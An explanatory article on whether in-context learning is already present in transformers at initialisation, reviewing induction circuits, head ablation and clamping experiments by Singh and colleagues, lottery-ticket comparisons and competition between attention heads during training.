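# Is in-context learning already present in a transformer at initialisation?

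## In-context learning and four meanings of "latent at initialisation"

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a neural network to use examples or patterns in its input to produce an answer, without changing its weights. It became famous through large language models. When given a few English words with their French translations and then a new English word, such a model will usually supply the French. These models are transformers, a type of network that begins training with random weights. ICL first appears in a transformer's behaviour some way into training, often quite suddenly.

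That timing leaves two explanations open. Training may build the ability from nothing, or it may bring out something that the random starting weights already held. People who favour the second explanation call the ability "latent at initialisation", but the phrase covers at least four claims. One is almost certainly false and another is true almost by construction, so an experiment that bears on one may have no bearing on the others.

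### How a transformer works

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens. In a language model these are words or pieces of words, but in several of the experiments below some are images. The network turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and adds information about the token's position. This is the starting content of the residual stream, a running vector for each position. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the stream as a communication channel shared by all the network's parts. The parts are arranged in layers, and each part reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream therefore contains the original embedding plus the sum of everything the earlier parts wrote, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. After the last layer, the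 network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including the current one, then scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much each position's value contributes to a total, which the head multiplies by a fourth matrix and adds to the stream. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately, but many small experimental models leave them out.

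Initialisation means the random weights that all these matrices have before the first training step. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, which may include the starting weights, the order of the training data or both. Training uses gradient descent. The network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far they fall short, and the training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, the weights hold associations from the training data. Answering from those associations is in-weights learning (IWL). In ICL, the network instead works out the rule from its current input, during a single pass and with its weights fixed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes this as a contrast between slow parameter updates and fast computation.

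Researchers measure ICL in two ways, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. One is few-shot performance, which is how well the model solves a new instance of a task after seeing solved instances in its input. The other doesn't require a task and measures how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. The paper uses this second measure, taking the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means more ICL. The small experiments at the centre of this debate use few-shot tasks.

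### The induction circuit on a five-token sequence

In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", A is paired with 0 and B with 1, so the next token should be 0. If the pairings change from one sequence to the next, stored knowledge doesn't help, and the network has to look up the answer in the sequence itself.

A single head that matches on content attends to the wrong token in this lookup. From the last position, it can easily find the earlier A, since the two tokens have the same content. But the answer is the token after that A, 0, whose content doesn't match.

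Two heads in different layers solve the problem. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's content forward. The stream at the position of 0 then records both that the current token is 0 and that the previous token was A. Likewise, the stream at the position of 1 now carries a trace of B. In the later layer, an induction head forms a query from the final A and compares it with those traces. The match is at the position of 0, so the head attends there, copies the 0 and raises its probability as the next token. Together, the two heads form an induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues report that induction heads occur in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, which is consistent with the need for two steps.

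Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, break the same process into five steps. The previous-token head must (1) attend to the right place and (2) copy what is there. The induction head must then (3) read its query, key and value from the right parts of the stream, (4) match the query to the key, and (5) copy the value to the output. They track a head's progress by its induction strength, which is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one. In "A 0 B 1 A", that is the last token's attention to 0 minus its attention to 1.

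Olsson and colleagues have strong causal evidence that this circuit accounts for most ICL in small attention-only models, but their evidence for large models with MLPs is mainly correlational. They argue that the same heads also perform a looser kind of completion, in which the earlier token only has to resemble the current one. An experiment on induction circuits in a two-layer network is therefore a good test of how that network learns in context, but a less certain guide to how a large language model does.

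### The shared few-shot task

Several of the experiments use the five-token sequence with pictures in place of letters. The network sees an image and its label, a second image and its label, and then a query image from the same class as one of the first two. It must give the query's label. The images are handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, and a separate, pretrained image network converts them into vectors for the transformer.

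What the network can learn depends on whether each character keeps the same label from one sequence to the next. In the 2024 experiments, Singh and colleagues usually used 50 characters and five labels, and reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so that only ICL could reduce the loss. Accuracy plateaued at about 50% during training. Random guessing among five labels would give 20%, so the network had by then learned to choose between the two labels in its context, but not which of them was right. The loss then fell suddenly, in what is called a phase change, and accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction circuits formed.

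Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, kept the format but gave each class a permanent label, with 12,800 classes and 20 images in each. The context still always included an image of the query's class, a property they call burstiness. More than one strategy works on this data. A network can compare the query with the images in context, which is ICL. It can also recall the query's permanent label and use it to pick between the two labels in context, a hybrid they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

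On ordinary training sequences the two strategies give the same answers, so the experimenters wrote test sequences on which the answers differ. In one test they replaced the permanent labels with 0 and 1. Memorised labels don't help here, so accuracy above 50% indicates ICL. In another they swapped the two labels in context. A network that relies on ICL follows the swap and scores 1, while one that relies on CIWL keeps the old pairing and scores 0. Over a long training run, ICL emerged on this data and later faded as CIWL took over, an example of transience.

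### Ablation after training and from the first step

Ablating a head means removing its contribution, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much worse the network then performs. The heads in a layer share a final projection that mixes their results. Zeroing a head's output before this projection removes only that head, but zeroing part of the layer's output afterwards doesn't isolate any one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two procedures on a copying task. Their estimates of each head's importance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

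Even a careful ablation of a head in a trained network tests the remaining parts immediately, using weights that developed while that head was present. If performance collapses, the network in its current state relies on that head. The collapse is no evidence about whether training would have found another way to perform the task if the head had never been available. Barez and colleagues argue that ablating an induction head in the final model establishes that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but cannot support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop.

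A small drop in accuracy after deleting a head is just as easy to misread, because it can suggest that the head does little. In their fully trained network, Singh and colleagues found that deleting the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1%, and deleting any other single head lowered it by almost nothing. Yet the strongest head could reach 98% accuracy with every other head in its layer switched off. The remaining heads could compensate when it was deleted.

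A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked individual heads across checkpoints of several language models. Many of the function-vector heads, which write a compact representation of the task into the stream, began as induction heads. They saw no heads change in the other direction. Ablating the final model therefore tests some heads in a role they did not have when the ability formed. Outside transformers, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) similarly reports that removing neurons tuned to particular classes did more damage early in training than late, except in the last part of the network, where those neurons stayed important throughout.

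Testing what an ability needs in order to form requires intervening on training itself. Singh and colleagues built software for this in 2024. Their method, clamping, holds a chosen activation at a chosen value throughout training. Clamping a head off means holding its output at zero. The head then receives no gradient, so it never learns, and its random initial weights have no effect on the network's output. The other heads can adapt over the whole training run, unlike those in a finished network.

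The test needs two training runs. In the first, the experimenter trains the model normally and ablates heads in its checkpoints to find the ones ICL depends on. In the second, the experimenter trains again from the same starting weights with those heads disabled. The starting weights must be the same because head 4 in one random network does not correspond to head 4 in another.

### Four claims and their predictions

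The table gives each claim a name and the result to expect from that retraining test if the claim is true.

| Claim | What the starting weights supposedly provide | Result of clamping off the eventual ICL heads from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made ability | A network that already performs the task | No emergence |
| Extractable circuit | A working circuit that someone could pick out by choosing a subnetwork or an input encoding | No change |
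| Head start | Some heads that begin closer to the solution than others | Delay |
| Assignment | A choice of which heads will do the job, with no bearing on whether the network learns it | Other heads take over, at about the usual time |

Ready-made ability is the literal reading of "already present", and it hardly needs a retraining test because running an untrained network would reveal it. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that small, randomly initialised versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 kept predicting the same few tokens when given random sequences. This is the opposite of ICL, in which the output depends on the context. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that even simpler information, the overall frequency of each token, was not encoded at initialisation in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. That encoding appeared within a few thousand training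 steps. It would be odd if a network that didn't encode which tokens are common already had two heads in different layers working together. Someone could still argue that the circuit is present but the rest of the untrained network masks its effect. In that case, the clamp would destroy the circuit, and training would have nothing left to uncover.

The extractable circuit is a much safer claim, because it allows someone to extract the circuit by deleting weights or choosing the input. A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well without weight training after the other weights are deleted. Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a transformer with one layer, one head and random weights can approximate any function in a broad class, given a suitable soft prompt, which is a sequence of freely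 chosen vectors placed before the input. In their construction, each prompt vector represents one known point xᵢ of the function and its value yᵢ. They solve a set of linear equations so that a new input x attends to that vector in proportion to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²), where h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The output is then close to a weighted average of the known values, with the nearest points weighted most heavily.

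That looks a lot like learning from examples, but Hsu and Lai compute the prompt from the particular random weights and the particular function. In the usual theory of ICL, the form of the input is fixed and the weights have to suit it. Hsu and Lai's theorem is about what a random network can compute when given a specially computed prompt, and ordinary tokens would not make it compute the same thing. Clamping should change nothing here, because the construction works for almost every draw of random weights and so works for the heads that remain after the clamp. The retraining test therefore provides little evidence for or against this claim, and the claim does little to explain why ordinary training arrives at ICL when it does.

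On the head-start view, no attention head performs ICL at initialisation, but some need less adjustment than others and so learn it first. If those heads are removed, the next-best heads need more adjustment, so ICL should still emerge, but later. Singh and colleagues considered a strong version of this view in 2025, that typical starting weights happen to lie close to an ICL solution. When they retrained with the relevant first-layer heads clamped off, ICL emerged slightly late. This delay is weaker evidence for a head start than it appears, because a layer with fewer heads may learn more slowly whichever heads it has lost. Clamping off the same number of heads that play no part in ICL and comparing the delays would help distinguish the two explanations.

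Assignment must be true in at least a weak sense. The heads in a layer have the same form and their outputs are added together, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe heads as interchangeable before training, and treat their later specialisation as a kind of symmetry breaking. If two heads in the same layer began with exactly the same weights, gradient descent would give both the same update at every step, and they would stay identical. They can specialise differently only if their random starting weights differ.

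It is an empirical question whether those weights determine the outcome or whether the order of the data can change it. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) found that the starting weights determined which of three possible induction circuits formed in a simplified three-layer model with one head per layer. Assignment is also compatible with a head start, since the heads that begin closest may be the ones that take on the role. In that case, the clamp should produce both a takeover and a delay.

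## Retraining with the heads behind in-context learning switched off

The retraining test came out of an attempt to explain why ICL appears if it later fades. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) first reported the fading in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained transformers on a task they could solve either from context or from memory. ICL emerged and then gave way to stored associations, while the training loss kept falling. It makes sense that a network would end up with whichever strategy has the lower loss, but it is less clear why it would learn ICL first.

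One possible explanation, the strong head-start view, is that typical starting weights happen to lie near an ICL solution, so training would reach that solution first and later move away from it. Singh and colleagues examined this hypothesis in an appendix to their 2025 paper. They reasoned that if it were true, the ICL circuits would be "largely present" before training, and disabling them from the first step should stop ICL from emerging.

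### The network and its training data

The network has two attention-only layers with eight heads each. Its residual stream has 64 dimensions, and each head has eight. The network also learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence. When Singh and colleagues tried two other standard ways of encoding position instead, ICL did not emerge in a network of this size. They suspect that previous-token heads were too difficult to learn without the position vectors. If so, the architecture has to make this kind of head easy to learn, because random weights are not enough by themselves.

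Omniglot has only 1,623 handwritten characters. Flipping and rotating them gives 12,984 classes, and the experimenters picked 12,800 of these at random for training. The data is bursty, like natural language, where a word that has appeared once in a passage is likely to appear again.

CIWL, the strategy that eventually dominates on this data, relies on heads in the second layer. These heads attend from the query directly to the label its class had in training, wherever that label appears in the context, and copy it to the output. With 12,800 classes to learn, CIWL develops more slowly than ICL.

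### Test sequences that separate the strategies

Suppose P, Q and R are characters whose permanent labels are 24, 37 and 41. The table shows the output each strategy gives for a training sequence and for three kinds of test sequence, which the experimenters call evaluators.

| Type of sequence | Example | Answer from ICL | Answer from CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | P 24 Q 37 P | 24 | 24 |
| ICL evaluator | P 0 Q 1 P | 0 | A guess between 0 and 1 |
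| CIWL evaluator | Q 24 R 41 P | A guess between 24 and 41 | 24 |
| Flip evaluator | P 37 Q 24 P | 37 | 24 |

In the CIWL evaluator, neither image in the context matches the query, so a network can't find the answer by comparing images. The query's permanent label appears in the context, but next to a different character. The Flip score runs from 0 for pure CIWL to 1 for pure ICL and measures which strategy dominates when a network has some of both. In all three tests, the experimenters compare only the network's outputs for the two labels in the context, so guessing scores 50%.

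They also tested for pure IWL with sequences such as "Q 37 R 41 P", where the correct label, 24, is missing from the context. Even in a run 16 times as long as the main one, accuracy reached only 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for guessing among all 12,800 labels. So in practice the network was using either ICL or CIWL.

In the normal run, ICL dominated early in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the Flip score fell over that period as CIWL took over. By the end of training, accuracy on the CIWL evaluator was 98.7%.

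### Removing heads 1, 4 and 7

To find the first-layer heads that ICL relied on, Singh and colleagues tracked through training how strongly each head attended from a label to the image just before it, and from the label to itself. In the normal run, ICL faded as first-layer heads shifted their attention from the previous token to the current one. The first-layer heads that attended to the previous token during the ICL period were heads 1, 4 and 7.

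The experimenters checked this by ablating the three heads together in checkpoints from around the peak of ICL, after about 3 million to 15 million training sequences. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator fell to chance. At 32 sequences per step, these checkpoints come from roughly 94,000 to 470,000 steps into training, so the network's weights were already far from their initial values.

They then retrained the network from the same starting weights, with the three heads switched off from the first step. ICL still emerged, slightly later than in the normal run, and then faded a little more slowly. The paper describes and plots these differences for a single run but doesn't quantify the delay. Singh and his co-authors rejected the hypothesis, concluding that there is "strong dynamical pressure" for ICL to emerge regardless of the starting weights.

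Both ablations removed heads 1, 4 and 7 from the first layer and left the same five heads, but they had opposite results. In the trained checkpoints, the remaining five heads could not support ICL. When the model was trained from the start without the other three, at least one of the five learned to support it. The paper does not report which, or whether ICL in the normal run needed all three of the removed heads or only one or two.

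### Blocking previous-token attention in every head

Another experiment in the same appendix did prevent ICL, and tested whether a network has to learn ICL before it can learn CIWL. Singh and colleagues left all the heads in place but stopped every first-layer head from attending to the previous token, and trained on the same bursty data. ICL never emerged, but CIWL developed much as it had before, so a network doesn't need to learn ICL first. A one-layer transformer, which cannot form an induction circuit, learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer network.

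This experiment confirms that a clamp can keep ICL from emerging and that the evaluators detect its absence, so the return of ICL without heads 1, 4 and 7 in the retraining test is unlikely to be a fault in the method. The network failed to learn ICL when no first-layer head could attend to the previous token, so the heads that replaced 1, 4 and 7 were very probably previous-token heads too, and training seems to have used them to rebuild the same kind of circuit.

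Other circuits could solve the task. With only two labelled images in the context, a network could work by elimination. A first-layer head could copy the first image's content to the position of the second label, which the block allows because those two tokens are not adjacent. A second-layer head could then attend to the first label if the query matched that content, and to the second label otherwise. The network did not learn this solution or any other during the run. The pressure the experimenters describe therefore seems to favour one particular circuit and to have no effect when that circuit is unavailable.

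### Which lottery tickets the result rules out

The idea of lottery tickets inspired the hypothesis about starting weights, although Singh and colleagues note that the two are not quite the same. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained image classifiers, deleted the weights that ended up closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the original weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network.

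They hypothesise that a random network contains at least one subnetwork like this. Let θ₀ be the full set of starting weights, and let m be a mask of zeros and ones with far fewer ones than θ₀ has weights. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written m ⊙ θ₀, deletes the weights where m is zero. The hypothesis is that, for some such mask, the network m ⊙ θ₀ can be trained to match the full network's accuracy in at most the same number of steps.

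Frankle and Carbin keep the supposed ticket and delete the rest of the network, whereas the ICL experiment deletes only part of the supposed ticket. A network whose ticket trains well alone may also train well without part of that ticket, because it can contain other good subnetworks. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train than sparse ones because they contain more subnetworks from which training might recover a winning ticket. If that is right, it is unsurprising that a network could lose three heads and still learn ICL.

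The clamp also left most of the network alone. At this width, each head has four 64 × 8 matrices, or 2,048 weights, so the three heads account for 6,144 of the 32,768 attention weights, just under 19%. The other five heads in the first layer and all eight in the second began with the same random values as in the normal run. The result is therefore good evidence against a ticket that depends on heads 1, 4 and 7, but much weaker evidence against one spread thinly across the network, or a redundant one in which several first-layer heads are equally suitable for the previous-token role.

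Trained networks do show this kind of redundancy. Singh's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers*, repeats both retraining experiments without additional controls, and also traces the connections between heads in a network trained on the simpler 50-character task. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads and fed overlapping sets of induction heads. When Singh ablated them one at a time, only one had a strong effect. The contributions of the other two became visible when Singh left a single first-layer head active at a time. Several heads can evidently learn the same role, but this does not show how close any of them were to it at initialisation.

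If almost any random head can become a previous-token head, the version of the claim that allows redundant tickets is too weak to be interesting, because calling those heads "tickets" adds nothing to the observation that attention heads are trainable. The claim would have content only if some heads started in a better position than others, or if random transformers in general started unusually close to ICL.

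The second possibility, that almost every random transformer starts close to an ICL solution, is what the original hypothesis proposes, and the retraining test is poorly suited to refuting it. The heads start with independent random weights, so removing three of them leaves, in effect, another random transformer with five heads in its first layer instead of eight. If typical random transformers start near an ICL solution, this one probably does too, and ICL should emerge from it. The five remaining heads may be slightly worse placed than average, because they did not take on the role in the normal run. The return of ICL is therefore fairly convincing evidence against a lucky set of heads, but it has little bearing on the second possibility. A more direct objection to that possibility is that the same architecture struggled to learn from data that only ICL could solve, which would be surprising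 if it had started next to an ICL solution.

### Training from other starting weights

Singh and colleagues also repeated normal training with different seeds for the starting weights and for the generation and order of the data. Changing the data seed made little or no difference to ICL's rise and fall. Changing the starting weights shifted exactly when ICL disappeared, but the curves kept the same general shape.

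This robustness across seeds is further evidence that ICL doesn't depend on a rare arrangement of starting weights, since most seeds would then have lacked it. The experimenters present it as a reason to doubt that typical starting weights are close to an ICL solution, but it doesn't support that doubt, because ICL would also emerge from nearly all seeds if nearly all starting weights were close to one.

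The robustness also depends on the data. In other experiments in the thesis, Singh replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models, grouped into classes by similarity. On this data, ICL was more sensitive to the starting weights, and with at least one seed it did not emerge. Starting weights can therefore affect whether a network learns ICL, at least when the data makes ICL difficult to learn.

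A failure like this may begin as a delay in learning ICL. Singh and colleagues switched partly trained CIWL networks to bursty data and found that ICL can emerge on that data only while CIWL is still incomplete. If poor starting weights slow ICL down enough, CIWL may form first and prevent it. With 12,800 image classes, CIWL forms slowly, so a network that has lost three heads can still learn ICL a little late. The same loss might prevent ICL altogether on data that a network can memorise faster.

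Starting weights also affect how well the two layers work together. Singh trained three networks from different seeds until each had previous-token heads, then froze each trained first layer and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new second layer always started from the same random weights, which were the initial second-layer weights of one of the three networks. It learned much faster with that network's first layer than with either of the others, even though all three first layers were sufficient. Singh's explanation is that the second layer has to read from the part of the residual stream that the first layer writes to, and that which part this is depends on initialisation.

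This means that the second layer's random starting weights influence the form the circuit takes, and clamping heads 1, 4 and 7 left all of those weights in place. It doesn't mean that one seed was closer to ICL than another, because the matching first layer had trained alongside a second layer with the same starting weights and had already adapted to them.

### Missing controls

The most obvious missing control is clamping off three heads that ICL did not use, which would separate a head start from the effect of having fewer heads. There are ten ways to choose three of the remaining five heads, and it should be practical to try them all in a network this small.

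Researchers already use random heads as a comparison when they ablate trained language models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares ablating the 2% of heads in each layer that behave most like induction heads with ablating the same number of random heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablating induction heads generally damaged few-shot performance more than ablating random heads did. But when the experimenters left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random ones. Much of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from those that were also function-vector heads. In the retraining test, a comparison with random heads could similarly show that heads 1, 4 and 7 were not special at the start.

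Another option is to give heads 1, 4 and 7 new random weights instead of removing them. The network would then keep all eight first-layer heads and lose only the initial weights of those three. If ICL emerged at its usual time, the delay in the original experiment would probably be due to having fewer heads. If ICL was still late, the original initial weights must have helped.

Frankle and Carbin included this control. They kept the structure of each winning subnetwork but drew new starting weights for it, three times per subnetwork in case a single draw was unusually good or bad. In the digit-recognition network, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast with its original starting weights as with new ones, and was half a percentage point more accurate. They also trained randomly chosen subnetworks, which learned more slowly the smaller they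 were. From these comparisons, they attributed the advantage to the combination of structure and starting weights. The ICL experiment did not include equivalent comparisons.

The reverse experiment would keep the starting weights of heads 1, 4 and 7 and repeatedly redraw the rest of the network. If the same three heads kept becoming previous-token heads, their own starting weights would be enough to give them an advantage. If different heads became previous-token heads each time, any advantage the three had in the original run must have depended on the weights around them.

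Finally, the clamped training run needs repeating from many starting weights. The seed check covered only normal training, and Singh and colleagues ran the clamped version from a single start. Since the order of the data makes so little difference, the delay they saw is probably a real effect of the clamp in that network. But starting weights alone can shift the timing of the curves, and without several clamped runs we can't tell whether the delay is large compared with that variation. It is also unclear whether ICL would return from every start, or whether losing the main heads would hold it back in some networks until CIWL had already formed.

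## Training with a single induction head

The clamped network retrained without heads 1, 4 and 7 had fewer heads than the normal one, so its delay could come from losing those particular heads or from losing any three. An earlier experiment avoids this problem. In the 2024 paper that introduced clamping, Singh and colleagues switched off seven of the eight heads in the second layer and trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, leaving a different head on each time. All eight networks had the same number of working heads, so that number can't explain a difference between them.

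### How clamping works during training

The idea of clamping comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to switch selected neurons on or off. Clamping sets selected activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. The training program takes two extra inputs, a set of replacement values and a mask that marks where to use them. Wherever the mask applies, the program overwrites the computed activation with the replacement and continues the computation with that value.

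The program then works backwards from the loss to find the gradient for each weight in the clamped network. A weight that can no longer affect the output gets no gradient and doesn't change, while the others adapt to the clamp. For example, if the experimenter fixes where a head attends, its query and key matrices stop changing, but its value and output matrices can still learn what to copy. The replacement doesn't have to be a constant. In one clamp, the experimenters replaced the network's output scores for the two labels in the context with one head's attention scores for the same labels. The gradient could pass back through those attention scores, so the head could still learn where to attend.

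Singh and colleagues point out that measuring or ablating heads in the checkpoints of a normal run gives only correlational evidence about learning, because a head may grow stronger as accuracy rises without causing the rise. Clamping requires a new training run for each question, but with a network this small, a normal run of a million sequences took only about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

### Eight runs with one second-layer head each

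The network is the same size as the one in the 2025 experiment, but it uses rotary embeddings instead of learned position vectors. Rotary embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Previous-token heads still formed, so a network of this size can learn them without position vectors, at least on this data.

This experiment uses the 50-character task with five reshuffled labels and one image per character. There are 1,225 ways to choose two characters, ten ways to choose two labels, and eight ways to arrange each combination into a sequence. Setting aside a fifth of the label pairs for testing leaves 78,400 training sequences. The full network also succeeded on the unseen label pairs and on 100 unseen characters, which shows that it had learned a general method rather than memorising the training sequences.

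Each of the eight heads learned the task when it was the only active head in its layer. The single-head networks all reached the full network's near-perfect training accuracy, but their phase changes came later. The results for these networks include only training curves, not tests on unseen characters and labels, but memorisation seems unlikely given how the full network solved the task with the same data.

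Any of the eight sets of random weights was an adequate starting point for learning induction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a particular head has the ability before training, because the seven runs without that head should then have had difficulty. The result fits the assignment view, on which the starting weights affect which heads perform induction but not whether the network can learn it.

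The eight phase changes came at different times, however, which is better evidence for a head start than the delay in the 2025 experiment. The number of heads can't explain the differences, because it was the same in every run. The order of the data probably can't either, since changing it made little or no difference in other runs. The remaining explanation is the starting weights of the head left on. Some heads were evidently better placed to learn than others, although the experiment doesn't show why. The advantage need not come from larger starting weights, which Musat and colleagues found did not reliably predict which circuit wins in their simplified model.

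These runs limited only the second layer to one head, and all eight first-layer heads were still on. In the fully trained network, three of those eight were previous-token heads, and removing the other five while holding the second layer's attention fixed reduced accuracy to 34%. The second layer still attended to the right positions, but part of the content it copied came from those five heads. A single induction head can therefore learn the task with a full first layer, which is a weaker result than learning it with one head in each layer.

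### Redundancy in the finished network

After normal training, by contrast, deleting even Head 3, the strongest induction head, lowers accuracy by only about 1%, so none of the eight heads seems to matter much by this test alone. Singh and colleagues therefore tried the opposite ablation, switching off all the second-layer heads except one. The table lists the heads from strongest to weakest by induction strength, with the accuracy each achieved alone.

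| Second-layer head | Accuracy alone, all sequences | Accuracy alone, sequences Head 3 gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 0% (by definition) |
| 1 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 75.1% | 71.7% |
| 7 | 58.9% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 64.7% | 56.4% |
| 0 | 40.3% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 42.9% | 33.0% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 16.6% |

Heads 0, 4 and 6 scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from picking one of the two labels in the context at random. But each reached near-perfect accuracy when it was the only second-layer head from the first step of training. Head 6's 29% therefore reflects the role it developed alongside seven other heads, and is very weak evidence of what it could have learned from its starting weights.

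Deleting a head measures what it adds when all the others are present. If several heads favour the same answer, the model usually still gives that answer after any one of them is deleted, so each appears dispensable. Leaving only one head on shows what that head can do without the others.

The seven weaker heads can replace Head 3 because their outputs add up. None of them exceeds 77% alone, but together they reach about 98%. When the experimenters switched heads on one at a time, from strongest to weakest, the loss fell with each addition, even when Head 3 stayed off throughout. This redundancy developed without dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network.

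Research on pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to make it smaller, inspired the keep-one-head test. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that they could remove a large percentage of the heads in trained language-processing models with little loss of performance. They also had early evidence that part of the benefit of multiple heads comes during training. The single-head runs are consistent with this, since the additional heads made learning faster but were not needed for the final accuracy.

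Large language models also still benefit from repetition without their strongest induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much a model benefits when a block of random tokens repeats. Disabling the five heads with the strongest induction attention removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of this benefit, depending on the model.

In a deep model, some of this resilience may come from later heads that change their behaviour after the deletion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports such a response in the language model Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one by one increased the net contribution of backup heads, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. This cannot happen after a deletion in the second layer of the two-layer network, because the other heads in that layer receive the same input as before and there is no later layer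 to respond. The spare capacity must therefore have existed before the deletion.

### The race between heads

Head 3 learned fastest when it was the only induction head. In the full network, it was also the first induction head to emerge and became the strongest. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be competing to reduce the loss, so that the one with the best start contributes the most.

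They take the idea from Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, who analysed networks that are linear apart from gates that open or close pathways for each input. In a simple case of their equations, several pathways contribute to one output whose target is s. Pathway i has two weights, aᵢ and bᵢ, and contributes their product. Up to a constant that sets the speed of learning, gradient descent changes the first weight at the rate

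daᵢ/dt = bᵢ (s − Σⱼ aⱼbⱼ)

and the second at the same rate with aᵢ in place of bᵢ. The bracket is the remaining error, which all the pathways share. A pathway with larger weights grows faster, and as it closes the gap to the target it leaves less error for the others to learn from. The fastest pathways therefore come to dominate the solution.

In the networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, some pathways learn faster because more tasks pass through them. But the eight heads in a transformer layer have the same structure and receive the same input, so nothing in the design makes one learn faster than the others. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analyse a one-layer model that must find the one informative token in a sequence. The heads first move together towards the average signal, and can separate only because of differences in their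 starting weights or noise in the training updates. When they separate depends on the details of the starting weights and varies from run to run.

A race in which each head's own speed decides the order of emergence explains Head 3 well but not Head 1. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network and the second strongest, but it was the third slowest of the eight when trained alone.

Singh and colleagues suspected that Head 3 helps Head 1 learn sooner, and tested this by training with two second-layer heads, Head 3 and one of the other seven. Every pair learned almost as fast as the full network. But the seven pairs still didn't go through their phase changes in the same order as the heads normally emerged. Interactions among three or more heads may be responsible.

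The later heads do not seem to learn to correct the errors Head 3 leaves behind. If they did, they would be especially accurate on the 1,553 training sequences that Head 3 gets wrong when used alone. The last column of the table shows that all seven are less accurate on these sequences than overall, so the sequences seem to be difficult for every head.

The way the heads copy labels gives this idea slightly better support. The experimenters forced each head to attend to the correct label, so any remaining errors came from copying. Head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5, which emerged later, made almost no mistakes on them. Even with perfect attention, Head 3 got 58 sequences wrong. Head 1 was right on 86.2% of these, compared with 82.8% overall, but with so few sequences the difference amounts to only two correct answers. The other six heads all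 did worse on the 58 than overall. Singh and colleagues reach no verdict on the hypothesis, which seems right.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a less competitive process. In a one-layer transformer that had to learn several attention patterns, all the heads first learned the most useful one. One head then moved on to the next pattern while the others compensated. Singh's task requires much less variety from the second layer, where all eight heads developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 may have been ahead of the others in learning this behaviour without ever preventing them from learning it.

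Whether heads emerge in sequence may depend on the training algorithm as well as the starting weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer that learns regression from examples in its input. From small starting weights, continuous-time gradient descent learns one head at a time, while spectral gradient descent learns all the heads together at the same rate. Neither analysis covers Adam, the algorithm Singh and colleagues used.

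### The check on five seeds

If the two rankings were unrelated, the head that learns fastest alone would still have a one-in-eight chance of being the strongest of the eight in the full network, so one network is weak evidence for a race. Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison with five seeds for the starting weights, which gave 40 second-layer heads in total. They defined a head's learning time as the number of sequences it needed, when trained alone, to bring the loss below 0.4 × log 2. The loss is log 2 on the plateau, where the network guesses between the two labels in the context, so a head that reaches this threshold is well into the phase change.

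Heads that learned faster when trained alone tended to become stronger induction heads. This correlation was weaker than the one between a head's induction strength and its accuracy when it was the only head left on after training. This is unsurprising because strength and accuracy are both measured on the finished head, whereas learning time comes from a separate training run.

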